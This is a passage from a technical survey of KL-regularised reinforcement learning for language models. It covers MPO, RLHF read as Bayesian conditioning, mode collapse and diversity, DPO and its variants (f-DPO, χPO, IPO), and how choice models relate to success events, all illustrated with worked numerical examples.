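(They write η for the temperature.) The dual g is a convex function of β alone, so it is easy to minimise. On the four responses, with their setting of ε = 0.1 and the rewards in place of Q, the minimum is at β ≈ 1.53. The posterior is then about 0.30 for A, 0.35 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.11 for D. The minimum value of g, −1.07, is the highest average reward any policy can reach within the limit ε. If we multiply every reward by ten, the dual gives β ≈ 15.3 and the same posterior. With β fixed at 1, the same scaling would have given D 98% of the probability.

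Third, the M-step fits the policy network to the weighted actions, and a small sample can badly distort this fit. Suppose we draw ten responses from the reference policy and get five As, three Bs and two Cs. Ten draws have a 60% chance of including no D. At β = 1, weighted maximum likelihood then gives A probability 0.23, B 0.37, C 0.41 and D zero. All later samples come from the new policy, so D, the best response, never appears again.

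MPO guards against this with a prior over the network's parameters, centred on their current values. "Maximum a posteriori" is the standard name for maximising a likelihood times a prior, so the posterior in the method's name is over parameters, not over actions. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that their prior is approximately a penalty on KL(π_old ‖ π_new), which makes the M-step objective

Σ_y q(y) log π(y) − λ KL(π_old ‖ π).

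If the policy can represent any distribution, the solution is (q + λπ_old)/(1 + λ), a weighted average of the target and the old policy. At λ = 1, D keeps a probability of 0.025 in the ten-draw example. Setting that probability to zero would make the penalty infinite.

In practice, MPO again replaces the penalty with a hard limit. For robot control, where the policy is a bell curve over actions, it separately limits how much the mean and the spread can change. The standard limits were 0.1 for the mean and 0.0001 for the spread, so the policy could move quickly to better actions without giving up exploration too early. The M-step learns only from samples with positive weights, but PMPO later extended it to learn from rejected responses too.

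### The control experiments

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid run. They used ten random seeds per task and the same settings throughout. They mainly compared MPO with PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns only from fresh experience, and DDPG, which reuses old experience. MPO needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories on average to reach its best performance, and PPO was about ten times slower on several tasks. On a harder course where a two-legged walker must get past obstacles, MPO needed about 70,000 trajectories to match the performance PPO reached after roughly a million.

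The comparison with PPO overstates what EM contributed, because MPO also had a Q-function and a replay buffer. A fairer test kept both and replaced the KL limits with a hand-set bonus for randomness. This version also did well with the right bonus, but that varied from task to task. EM's advantage over it was mainly stability and ease of tuning.

The same KL settings worked less well on five Atari games. MPO matched the best score on Pong but scored 10,317 on Q*bert, compared with 23,784 for C51, a contemporary method.

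Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *V-MPO*, adapted the method to learn only from fresh experience. V-MPO learns the value of each state instead of the value of every action, and an action's advantage is the amount by which the reward that followed exceeded the state's value. The weights are exponentials of the advantages. One agent trained on 57 Atari games at once reached a median score above human level after about 4 billion frames. All 24 of its training runs beat the best run of IMPALA, a leading policy-gradient system. V-MPO also reached higher final scores than MPO in simulated humanoid running, though it needed far more data.

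Song and colleagues define the binary event as the new policy improving on the old one, and say openly that for its likelihood they "choose a distribution that leads to our desired outcome". They also discard the worse half of each batch, which improved learning substantially, and justify this by setting the probability of improvement to zero for those actions. In their view, the formalism allows any transformation that preserves the ranking of actions. Among a thousand responses from the reference policy, dropping the worse half would remove all 500 As and leave B with 0.44, C with 0.36 and D with 0.20. EM works equally well with this likelihood and with the plain exponential, so its success on games does not show which one is right.

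### Fitting the posterior from either side

Policy-gradient training, the usual method for RLHF, has the same ideal solution as the E-step but approaches it differently. It draws responses from the current model, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. If we substitute the formula for the posterior into the penalised objective, we get

expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ posterior).

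The first term on the right does not depend on π, so training minimises KL(π ‖ posterior), usually called the reverse KL. The M-step minimises the forward KL, KL(q ‖ π), where q is the target. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two have the same solution whenever the policy can represent the target exactly. On the four responses, both give the reward-tilted distribution.

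They can differ a lot when the policy is more limited. Suppose a prompt asks for a city and its country, and the posterior gives 0.49 each to "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy", and 0.01 each to "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France". A very weak model must choose the two words independently.

| Policy | Paris, France | Rome, Italy | Mismatched pairs | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
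| Best by forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Best by reverse KL | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The policy trained with forward KL gives both correct answers but is wrong half the time. The policy trained with reverse KL is right 95% of the time but almost never gives Rome as an answer, and a mirror-image policy that favours Rome does equally well. Training the reverse-KL policy with forward KL improves its fit to the target but lowers its share of correct answers from 95% to 50%.

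Chan and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their setting, which rewards randomness as well as return, reducing the reverse KL, averaged over the states the new policy visits, always improves the policy. Reducing the forward KL can make it worse, unless the reduction is large enough and some further assumptions hold. In simple tasks with continuous actions, policies trained with forward KL explored more but could end up worse. There was no significant difference on their benchmark suite, which they suggest is because those tasks mostly have a single cluster of good actions.

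A real language model conditions each token on the earlier ones, so it could easily handle two cities. Matching a distribution over long responses is much harder. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model can easily learn to produce one valid answer, but spreading probability correctly over all valid answers requires coordinating its choices at every branch. The paper predicts that when β is small and the model cannot match the target, reverse KL will drive it towards a few valid answers.

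Minimising the forward KL would discourage this, but it requires samples from the posterior, which nobody can draw directly. EM instead reweights samples from the current policy, which works poorly when good responses are rare. At β = 0.1, the 50 Ds in a thousand reference samples would carry 98% of the weight. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for reasoning models, approximating the forward KL within each group of sampled responses.

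A model trained to cover its target can still lose old abilities. Supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL, can cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although Lambert notes that we might expect it to cause less. Covering new training data takes probability away from the model's earlier behaviour, whereas minimising reverse KL can shift one part of the distribution and leave the rest unchanged. An E-step target carries less of this risk than a separate dataset because it is a reweighted version of the model's own distribution.

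### What approximation costs

Even exact EM guarantees only a local maximum, and *Generative Models* (2026) recommends running it several times from different starting points. A developer with one expensive pretrained model can hardly do so. The starting policy also determines which responses EM can learn from. Peters and colleagues used relative entropy policy search to choose among strokes in a simulated table-tennis task. The success rate started at about 24% and could stall at 39%, but with a better starting policy it reached up to 59%.

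The proof that MPO keeps improving assumes exact Q-values, sufficiently small steps and a uniform prior over parameters, but the working algorithm uses a learned Q-function, a batch of samples and a prior chosen to favour the current parameters. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that Retrace may be unstable with neural networks, although it worked well in their experiments.

Neural networks also generalise, so fitting the weighted samples changes the policy in states that were not in the batch. The M-step limit controls these changes, whereas the E-step limit applies only to q. When Song and colleagues removed the M-step limit, their simulated humanoid learned poorly on a task that required it to run and jump over gaps using only camera images and measurements of its own body.

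For a language model, the E-step usually gets its scores from a reward model. The E-step therefore gives too much weight to any response that the reward model overrates, and the M-step trains the policy to produce that response more often.

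## KL-regularised fine-tuning of language models as Bayesian updating

Unlike MPO, preference training usually keeps one fixed prior, and an early version of this arrangement trained a neural network to write melodies.

### From melodies to human preferences

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, worked with a network that had learned from data to predict the next note of a tune. Its melodies wandered and repeated notes excessively. The rules of music theory could serve as a reward, but they don't fully describe a good melody, and training on them alone would overwrite what the network had learned from real music. The researchers therefore kept a frozen copy of the network, p, and trained another, q, to maximise

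(expected reward under q)/c − KL(q ‖ p).

The constant c plays the same role as β. The objective comes from KL control, for which Jaques and colleagues cite Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik. Kappen and colleagues' block-stacking problem belongs to the same field. Jaques and colleagues adapted two existing algorithms, one that measured divergence from a uniform policy and one that measured it from the previous iteration's policy. Their new step was to measure divergence from a model of real data.

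Another option is to add log p to the reward. On the four responses, with c = 1, this gives A a score of −2.69, B −2.20, C −2.40 and D −3.00, so the best policy always produces B. The KL penalty includes the same term but also rewards the new policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. With entropy included, the best policy is the reward-tilted distribution, in which B is the most likely response but not the only one.

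Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, credit their KL term to Jaques and colleagues. Working at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Ziegler's team replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on people's choices among four continuations of a text. With 5,000 such choices, they fine-tuned a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

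Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It rewards randomness, keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, and helps define the task. Raters judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the model wrote gibberish, even with a separate bonus for randomness. Such a bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over strings, almost all of which are gibberish.

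The parts of the control model changed as follows.

| Part | In control | In *Sequence Tutor* | In preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Often random | Add the chosen note to the tune | Add the chosen token to the text |
| Action prior | Uncontrolled behaviour, a uniform policy or the previous policy | Frozen network trained on melodies | Frozen language model, π_ref |
| Reward | Reward or cost at each step | Music-theory rules | One learned score for the whole response |
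| Horizon | Many steps | One step per note | One step per response, or one per token |

Both horizons in the last column are in use. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the one-step version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes token-level programs that spread the KL penalty over the tokens and add the reward model's score at the end, which gives the same total.

### Alignment as conditioning on success

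Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the optimal policy, π_ref exp(r/β) divided by a constant, but did not present it as a posterior. Korbak and colleagues did, and brought in the optimality variable to do so. Their argument runs:

1. The pretrained model is a prior over responses.
2. The reward is the log-probability of an event, O = 1, given the response.
3. We treat that event as observed.
4. The aligned model should therefore be the posterior given O = 1, and KL-regularised reinforcement learning approximates it by variational inference.

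The mathematical part takes only a few lines. Write p*(y) for the reward-tilted distribution. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log[p*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

We can substitute this into the penalised objective:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)
= E_π[β log(p*/π_ref) + β log Z − β log(π/π_ref)]
= β log Z − β KL(π ‖ p*).

The reference policy cancels inside the logarithms, and Z does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the remaining divergence is zero. This happens only when π equals p*. For example, at β = 1, a policy that gives each of the four responses probability 1/4 scores −1.186. The maximum is log Z = −1.143, and the difference of about 0.04 is that policy's divergence from the posterior.

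We introduce the optimality event O=1 by setting p(O=1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β). The objective divided by β is then the lower bound used in expectation-maximisation. The proof requires β > 0 and a finite Z, and the rest of the argument is interpretation.

### The reference policy as a prior

A prior usually expresses a belief about a hypothesis, but a pretrained model's probabilities reflect how often a kind of text follows a prompt rather than how good an answer it is. A popular misconception can therefore have a high prior probability. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, defends this prior on safety grounds. We can never be certain that we have the right reward function, and human writing contains much information about what people want. A model that stays close to the prior may act in ways that people can understand, although it also absorbs their biases.

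The reference policy is often not the raw pretrained model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned theirs on books and lowered its sampling temperature to make it less random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning. Korbak accounts for this by treating alignment as a continual process in which "today's posterior" becomes "tomorrow's prior". This is consistent with the algebra, since two stages with rewards r₁ and r₂ lead to π_ref exp(r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂)/Z, provided that each stage reaches its optimum and the second uses the first's result as its reference. But if both rewards measure the same quality, the procedure counts the same evidence twice.

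A prior can also be too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports a test on control tasks, using a reference policy whose average action reached 60% of optimal performance. Reducing the spread of actions around that average made the KL terms and gradients explode and the returns fall. Language models have a similar problem with responses that the reference policy rarely produces. If it produced D once in a million tries instead of once in twenty, D would have about 0.1% of the posterior at β = 0.1, compared with 98% in the original example.

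### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues give an example where the reward is a log-probability. Suppose r(y) is the log of the probability that y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and at β = 1 the posterior is the model's original distribution conditioned on the response being inoffensive.

Temperatures other than β = 1 change the strength of the evidence. If one response has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has 50%, conditioning on success favours the first by a factor of 1.8. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.8^10, or about 357, as though ten independent judges had all passed the response. Developers choose β for its effects. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted it during training until the model had moved a set distance from the reference, so the strength of the "evidence" depended on how far they wanted the model to move.

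Most reward models are not trained to predict such an event. Korbak and colleagues define O = 1 to mean that a language model is optimal, but their likelihood assigns a probability to each response rather than to the model. Here, O = 1 means that a response counts as a success, which fits the formula better but still doesn't specify what a rater should check.

No one has observed the optimality event either. People's comparisons are the actual observations, and the developer has already used them to fit the reward model r. A full Bayesian treatment would start with uncertainty about people's preferences and update on those comparisons. The standard method fits one reward model and treats its scores as exact, so it gives a guess about an unfamiliar kind of text as much weight as a score based on thousands of similar comparisons.

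### How close training comes to the posterior

The proof identifies the best possible policy, but a training run may end far from it. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a simple sentiment reward, estimating the optimum by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, their policies still had noticeably lower reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. Longer training largely closed the gap. They could not make the comparison at large divergences because too few of the original model's samples had high rewards.

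In the thesis, Korbak says that RLHF implements conditioning only "in the limit". Korbak separates this from the stronger "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which says that the models people train in practice behave like conditioned versions of the original. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) lists the hypothesis as an open problem and suggests tests, such as checking whether some prompt can always get a pretrained model to do whatever the RLHF model does.

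During RLHF training, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, a regularity that Korbak and colleagues mention but their account does not explain. The posterior formula can explain part of it. If rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, tilting raises the average by σ²/β and creates a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). Even for the four responses, the formula predicts a gain of 0.45 at β = 1, close to the actual gain of 0.46. However, the formula describes optimal policies at different temperatures, and a policy halfway through training need not be optimal at any temperature.

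Agents raise a further difficulty because their environment may respond randomly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) treats a proprietary model as the prior and samples from the posterior without retraining the model. The prior covers whole trajectories, including the environment's responses, so the posterior favours lucky responses, as in the gamble that led Levine to hold the dynamics fixed. A program that runs many simulations can keep the lucky run, but changing the agent's policy cannot make a tool more reliable.

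### What the Bayesian reading adds

Maximising reward minus a KL penalty gives the Bayesian posterior without defining an optimality event, so the Bayesian interpretation is useful only if it adds something beyond the formula.

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates modelling, which is choosing a target distribution, from inference, which is finding a way to approximate it. If a chatbot swears, the developer can ask whether the target distribution allowed swearing or the training failed to reach the target. Different methods can also share one target. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to approximate it, while filtering samples responses from the original model and discards the unacceptable ones.

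This is useful, but it requires only an explicit target distribution. The event helps when it has a meaning of its own, such as "contains no swear words", because that meaning determines what the target should be. If we define the event only by exponentiating a reward, it adds no information beyond the reward and β.

Korbak and colleagues also offer what they call a "double dissociation" argument. Reinforcement learning without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. Their example of the latter is generative distributional control, which trains a model towards an explicit target using forward KL and gets comparable results. They conclude that divergence minimisation, not reward maximisation, explains the success of RLHF.

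The second half of the argument shows that training doesn't have to take the form of reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that rewards are unimportant, because defining the target distribution still requires information about which responses to favour. The first half depends on how badly training goes without a KL penalty.

### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

Korbak and colleagues say that the KL term keeps a model fluent and diverse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states a version of this claim formally. If the reference policy gives every option some probability, the best penalised policy does too, so it cannot collapse onto a few options.

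The theorem is correct about zero probabilities, but a probability can be positive and still far too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, look at the ratio between two responses in the posterior:

p*(y₁)/p*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, which would almost never be sampled. Perfect training would cause this collapse, because the collapsed policy is the optimum of the objective.

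When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference policy at every β. If a maths problem has two correct solutions and the reference policy produces one 15 times as often as the other, so does the posterior. A Bayesian would expect this, since evidence that fits two possibilities equally well should not change their relative odds. GX-Chen and colleagues count it as a failure because they want every good response to have a high probability, whereas Korbak and colleagues wanted to preserve the reference policy's distribution, so the two papers disagree partly about what a diverse model should do.

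In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both answers. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, usually the 1 that the original model preferred. Equal rewards should have preserved the original model's odds between the two answers. Unless that model almost never produced a 2, these runs failed to reach the target distribution, which in Korbak's terms is a failure of inference.

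GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, MARA, that changes the target. It sets a reward threshold for good responses and finds the anchor z, the good response that the reference policy produces most often. It then sets the reward of every good response y to r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)]. When we tilt the reference policy by this reward, π_ref(y) cancels, so all good responses become equally likely. Here is the result on the four responses if a reward of at least −0.5 counts as good, which makes C the anchor.

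| Response | Reference | Posterior, β = 1 | Posterior, β = 0.1 | MARA, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.212 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.346 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.020 | 0.497 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.157 | 0.980 | 0.497 |

In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often. On creative questions, the better of two MARA versions averaged 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a widely used training method, and 4.01 for the original model. It also scored higher on a separate reward model. However, its answers were less diverse than the original model's on a measure based on the meaning of the text.

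MARA is hard to interpret as Bayesian updating. Its likelihood is higher for good responses that were rare under the prior, whereas evidence about a response's quality should not depend on how often the model previously produced it. Even so, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the target distribution explicitly, which is the modelling step that Korbak and colleagues wanted to treat separately.

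A moderate KL penalty helps preserve diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the penalty preserves some of a capable base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that it can hold back a weak base model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

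### Training with little or no penalty

Developers who train reasoning models on checkable answers now often omit the KL penalty. They commonly use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a family of open language models, calls removing the KL term "common practice" and reports that this caused no over-optimisation or instability. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero so that the model can discover behaviour its starting version rarely produces, such as answering quickly. The main GRPO runs in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) also use β = 0. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) directly compares the two settings on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and reports an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

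These results weaken the double dissociation argument because they show that reinforcement learning without a KL term does not always ruin a language model. They don't refute the point about diversity, since a model can solve more problems while losing alternative solutions.

A tiny penalty and no penalty also differ in theory. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference policy is right 1% of the time. At β = 0.1 the posterior is right 99.6% of the time, and lowering β further changes little. As β approaches 0, the posterior approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which is still a Bayesian update, as it was under the pass-or-fail rule that allowed only C and D.

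At exactly β = 0, the objective no longer includes the reference policy, so every policy that produces only C and D is equally good, including one that always produces C. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) covers both cases with one formula by letting the penalty's weight range from 0 to 1, but the posterior is the unique optimum only when the weight is positive.

The original model still matters as the starting point. In the EM example, k exact updates at temperature β led to the posterior at β/k, so a run that stops early could end near a reward-tilted distribution without any penalty towards the original model. Ordinary gradient steps need not follow that path, and without the penalty nothing corrects the model if it drifts. *APO* (2025) reports such drift in a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first, but its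 reasoning scores later fell while those of the penalised model kept rising. It also did worse on general benchmarks.

Some penalties use a different reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed on tasks with a single reward at the end, and adds a penalty with β = 0.04. This penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses, so it stabilises each update, as MPO's limits do, but does not tie the model to a fixed prior.

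For rewards learned from human preferences, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes a KL penalty towards a reference policy as typical. The direction of the penalty also affects which policy is best. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have accidentally estimated KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). The best policy under KL(π_ref ‖ π) is β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add to 1. On the four responses at β = 1, it gives A 0.230, B 0.256, C 0.223 and D 0.291, so D replaces B as the most likely response. Each response's weight depends, through Λ, on the rewards of all the others, so this policy is not a Bayesian update with a likelihood that depends only on the response itself.

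## Direct preference optimisation and its two separate exponentials

The reward-tilted distribution solves the penalised objective, but a language model has too many possible responses to compute Z(x) exactly. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO, which trains towards that solution by fitting the language model directly to recorded comparisons. It does not require Z(x), a separate reward model or sampling during training. DPO uses the exponential function once to turn rewards into a policy and once to turn them into probabilities of human choices, and the two uses have different justifications.

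### Where Z(x) cancels

Let π* be the best policy for a prompt x at temperature β, which is the reward-tilted distribution. As in the proof by Korbak and colleagues, we solve its formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

This still contains the unknown Z(x). But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

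r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log[π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)].

We can check this on the four responses at β = 1. The best policy raises the probability of D from 0.05 to 0.157, a log ratio of 1.14, and lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.212, a log ratio of −0.86. The true rewards are 0 for D and −2 for A, so both log ratios are too high by 1.14, which is −log Z. This offset cancels when we subtract, so the difference between D and A is 2 whether we use the log ratios or the true rewards.

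Bradley–Terry says that the chance of preferring y₁ is σ of the reward difference. We substitute the right-hand side above, replace π* with the model we are training, π_θ, and choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

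This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. Using it doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. If we add to every reward an amount that depends only on the prompt, the preferences and the best policy stay the same, so we can always choose the amount that makes Z(x) equal to 1. In the example, it is 1.14.

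Each training step adjusts the model in favour of the chosen response and against the rejected one. On a single pair, a small enough step widens the gap between their log-probabilities, but it can still lower both. The step's size is proportional to the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice. This is 0.5 at the start, when π_θ equals π_ref, and 0.12 once the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO-based RLHF, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

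### One exponential for the policy, another for the rater

The exponential in π*, which we can call the KL exponential, follows mathematically from the KL penalty, as in relative entropy policy search, regardless of what the rewards mean or where they come from. The exponential in Bradley–Terry, exp(r₁)/[exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)], which we can call the choice exponential, is an assumption about how people choose. Some derivations of it start from axioms about consistent choice, but whether raters satisfy those axioms is an empirical question.

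Neither exponential implies the other. Suppose raters' judgments contain normally distributed errors, so that the chance of preferring y₁ is Φ(r₁ − r₂), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The KL penalty still produces the reward-tilted distribution, Z(x) still cancels, and DPO's loss changes only in that Φ replaces σ. Conversely, raters could follow Bradley–Terry exactly while the developer used a penalty other than KL. Raheja and Pochhi accordingly treat the preference model and the regulariser as separate choices when they classify preference methods.

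The cancellation does not need a choice model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes REBEL, which takes numerical rewards for two responses and fits the difference in log-ratios to the difference in rewards by ordinary regression.

DPO's agreement with RLHF doesn't support Bradley–Terry either. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that both methods have the same ideal solution even when Bradley–Terry is false, as long as the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimiser. Both fit the same choice model, so an error in that model affects both.

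### Replacing the KL penalty

KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0,

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Setting f(u) = u log u gives the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and f(u) = −log u gives KL(π_ref ‖ π). Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, show that for many members of the family the best policy satisfies

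r(x, y) = β f′(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + a constant that depends only on x,

where f′ is the derivative of f. The constant cancels in a comparison just as β log Z(x) did, so we can put f′ in place of the logarithm in DPO's loss and leave Bradley–Terry alone. They call the result f-DPO. The exponential appears in ordinary DPO because the derivative of u log u is log u + 1, and the inverse of a logarithm is an exponential. For −log u the derivative is −1/u, and the best policy is the one with weights β/(Λ − r) that we met under the reversed KL penalty.

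The method works when f′ has no value at zero, which ensures that the best policy never gives zero probability to a response the reference policy can produce. If it did, each excluded response would add a term to the equation that would not cancel. This condition rules out the chi-squared divergence, because f(u) = (u − 1)²/2 (up to scale) has a derivative at zero.

Wang and colleagues compared several divergences on a dialogue dataset, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Training with the usual penalty gave the highest alignment accuracy, 67.2%, and the least diverse responses. Training with KL(π_ref ‖ π) gave the most diverse responses but an accuracy of only 54.3%. The results support using the usual penalty if accuracy matters most, but they don't show that preference learning requires the exponential.

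Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak. A reward learned from the reference policy's responses may be accurate for common responses but badly wrong for rare ones. The chi-squared divergence limits how much these errors can affect the new policy, because it measures how heavily that policy relies on responses that were rare in the data. Their method, χPO, adds this divergence to the KL penalty, which keeps all probabilities above zero. In the loss, χPO replaces log u with u + log u and clips extreme values.

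Under KL alone, π*/π_ref can grow exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β. The extra u in χPO limits this growth to linear. In a summarisation test with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO performed about equally well at a standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8%. After four passes, the win rates were 48.0% for χPO and 38.0% for DPO at the same β, and 51.6% and 0.5% at β = 0.005.

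### Replacing the choice model

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues keep the KL exponential and drop Bradley–Terry. Their general objective rewards a response by Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)), averaged over opponents y′ from a fixed distribution μ, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, this average is r(y) minus a constant, and the best policy is the same as DPO's. Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, leaves the probability as it is. A response's reward is then its win rate against μ, and the best policy is proportional to

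π_ref(y) exp(win rate of y / β).

A win rate is well defined even when preferences go in circles, and it always lies between 0 and 1. (The paper writes τ for β.) The resulting loss for a pair is

( log[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] − 1/(2β) )².

DPO keeps gaining by widening the gap between the two log-ratios. IPO gives the gap a target, 1/(2β), and penalises any excess.

The target matters when preferences look unanimous. If everybody prefers y₁ to y₂, Bradley–Terry can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward, so DPO's optimum gives y₂ zero probability whatever the KL penalty strength β. With only these two responses and a uniform reference policy and μ, IPO gives y₁ a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. Apparent unanimity is common. If 80% of raters would choose y₁, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and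 a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is less affected because its reward models underfit the data and so avoid infinite rewards.

At β = 0.1, each method would ideally produce the following results on the four responses. We assume unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model and, for IPO, opponents drawn from π_ref.

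| Response | Reference | DPO | f-DPO with KL(π_ref ‖ π) | χPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.049 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.500 | 0.378 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.980 | 0.916 | 0.376 | 0.306 |

The same preferences give D anything from 31% to 98%. Part of this spread comes from differences in scale. The rewards span 2 units and the win rates 0.41, so a developer using IPO would choose a smaller β to shift the model by the same amount. The original IPO paper also provides little evidence for the method, since its experiments used only three or four actions and no language model.

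Other objectives drop the choice model in different ways. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2026) maximise the marginal likelihood of the preferred text, which they approximate using the preference pair as samples. They report competitive or better alignment on models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters.

### Whether success events imply Bradley–Terry

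The exponentiated-reward likelihood gives each response a probability of success, but it does not specify how the success or failure of two responses determines which one is chosen. We have to add a rule for this, and the choice model depends on which rule we add.

Take C and B, with rewards of −0.5 and −1. If p(O=1 | y) = exp(r(y)), their success rates are s_C = 0.607 and s_B = 0.368. Suppose we draw one of the two at random, keep it if it succeeds, and otherwise start again. The response we keep is C with probability

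s_C / (s_C + s_B) = 0.607/0.974 = 0.62.

Since s = exp(r), this is exactly Bradley–Terry. It is also Bayes' rule with an equal prior on the two responses.

Now suppose we test both responses independently and record a preference only when exactly one succeeds. C wins with probability

s_C(1 − s_B) / [s_C(1 − s_B) + s_B(1 − s_C)] = 0.383/0.528 = 0.73.

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − s_C)(1 − s_B) turns this into σ(logit s_C − logit s_B), where logit s = log[s/(1 − s)] is the log-odds of success. The curve is still logistic, but it now depends on the difference in log-odds instead of the difference in r = log s.

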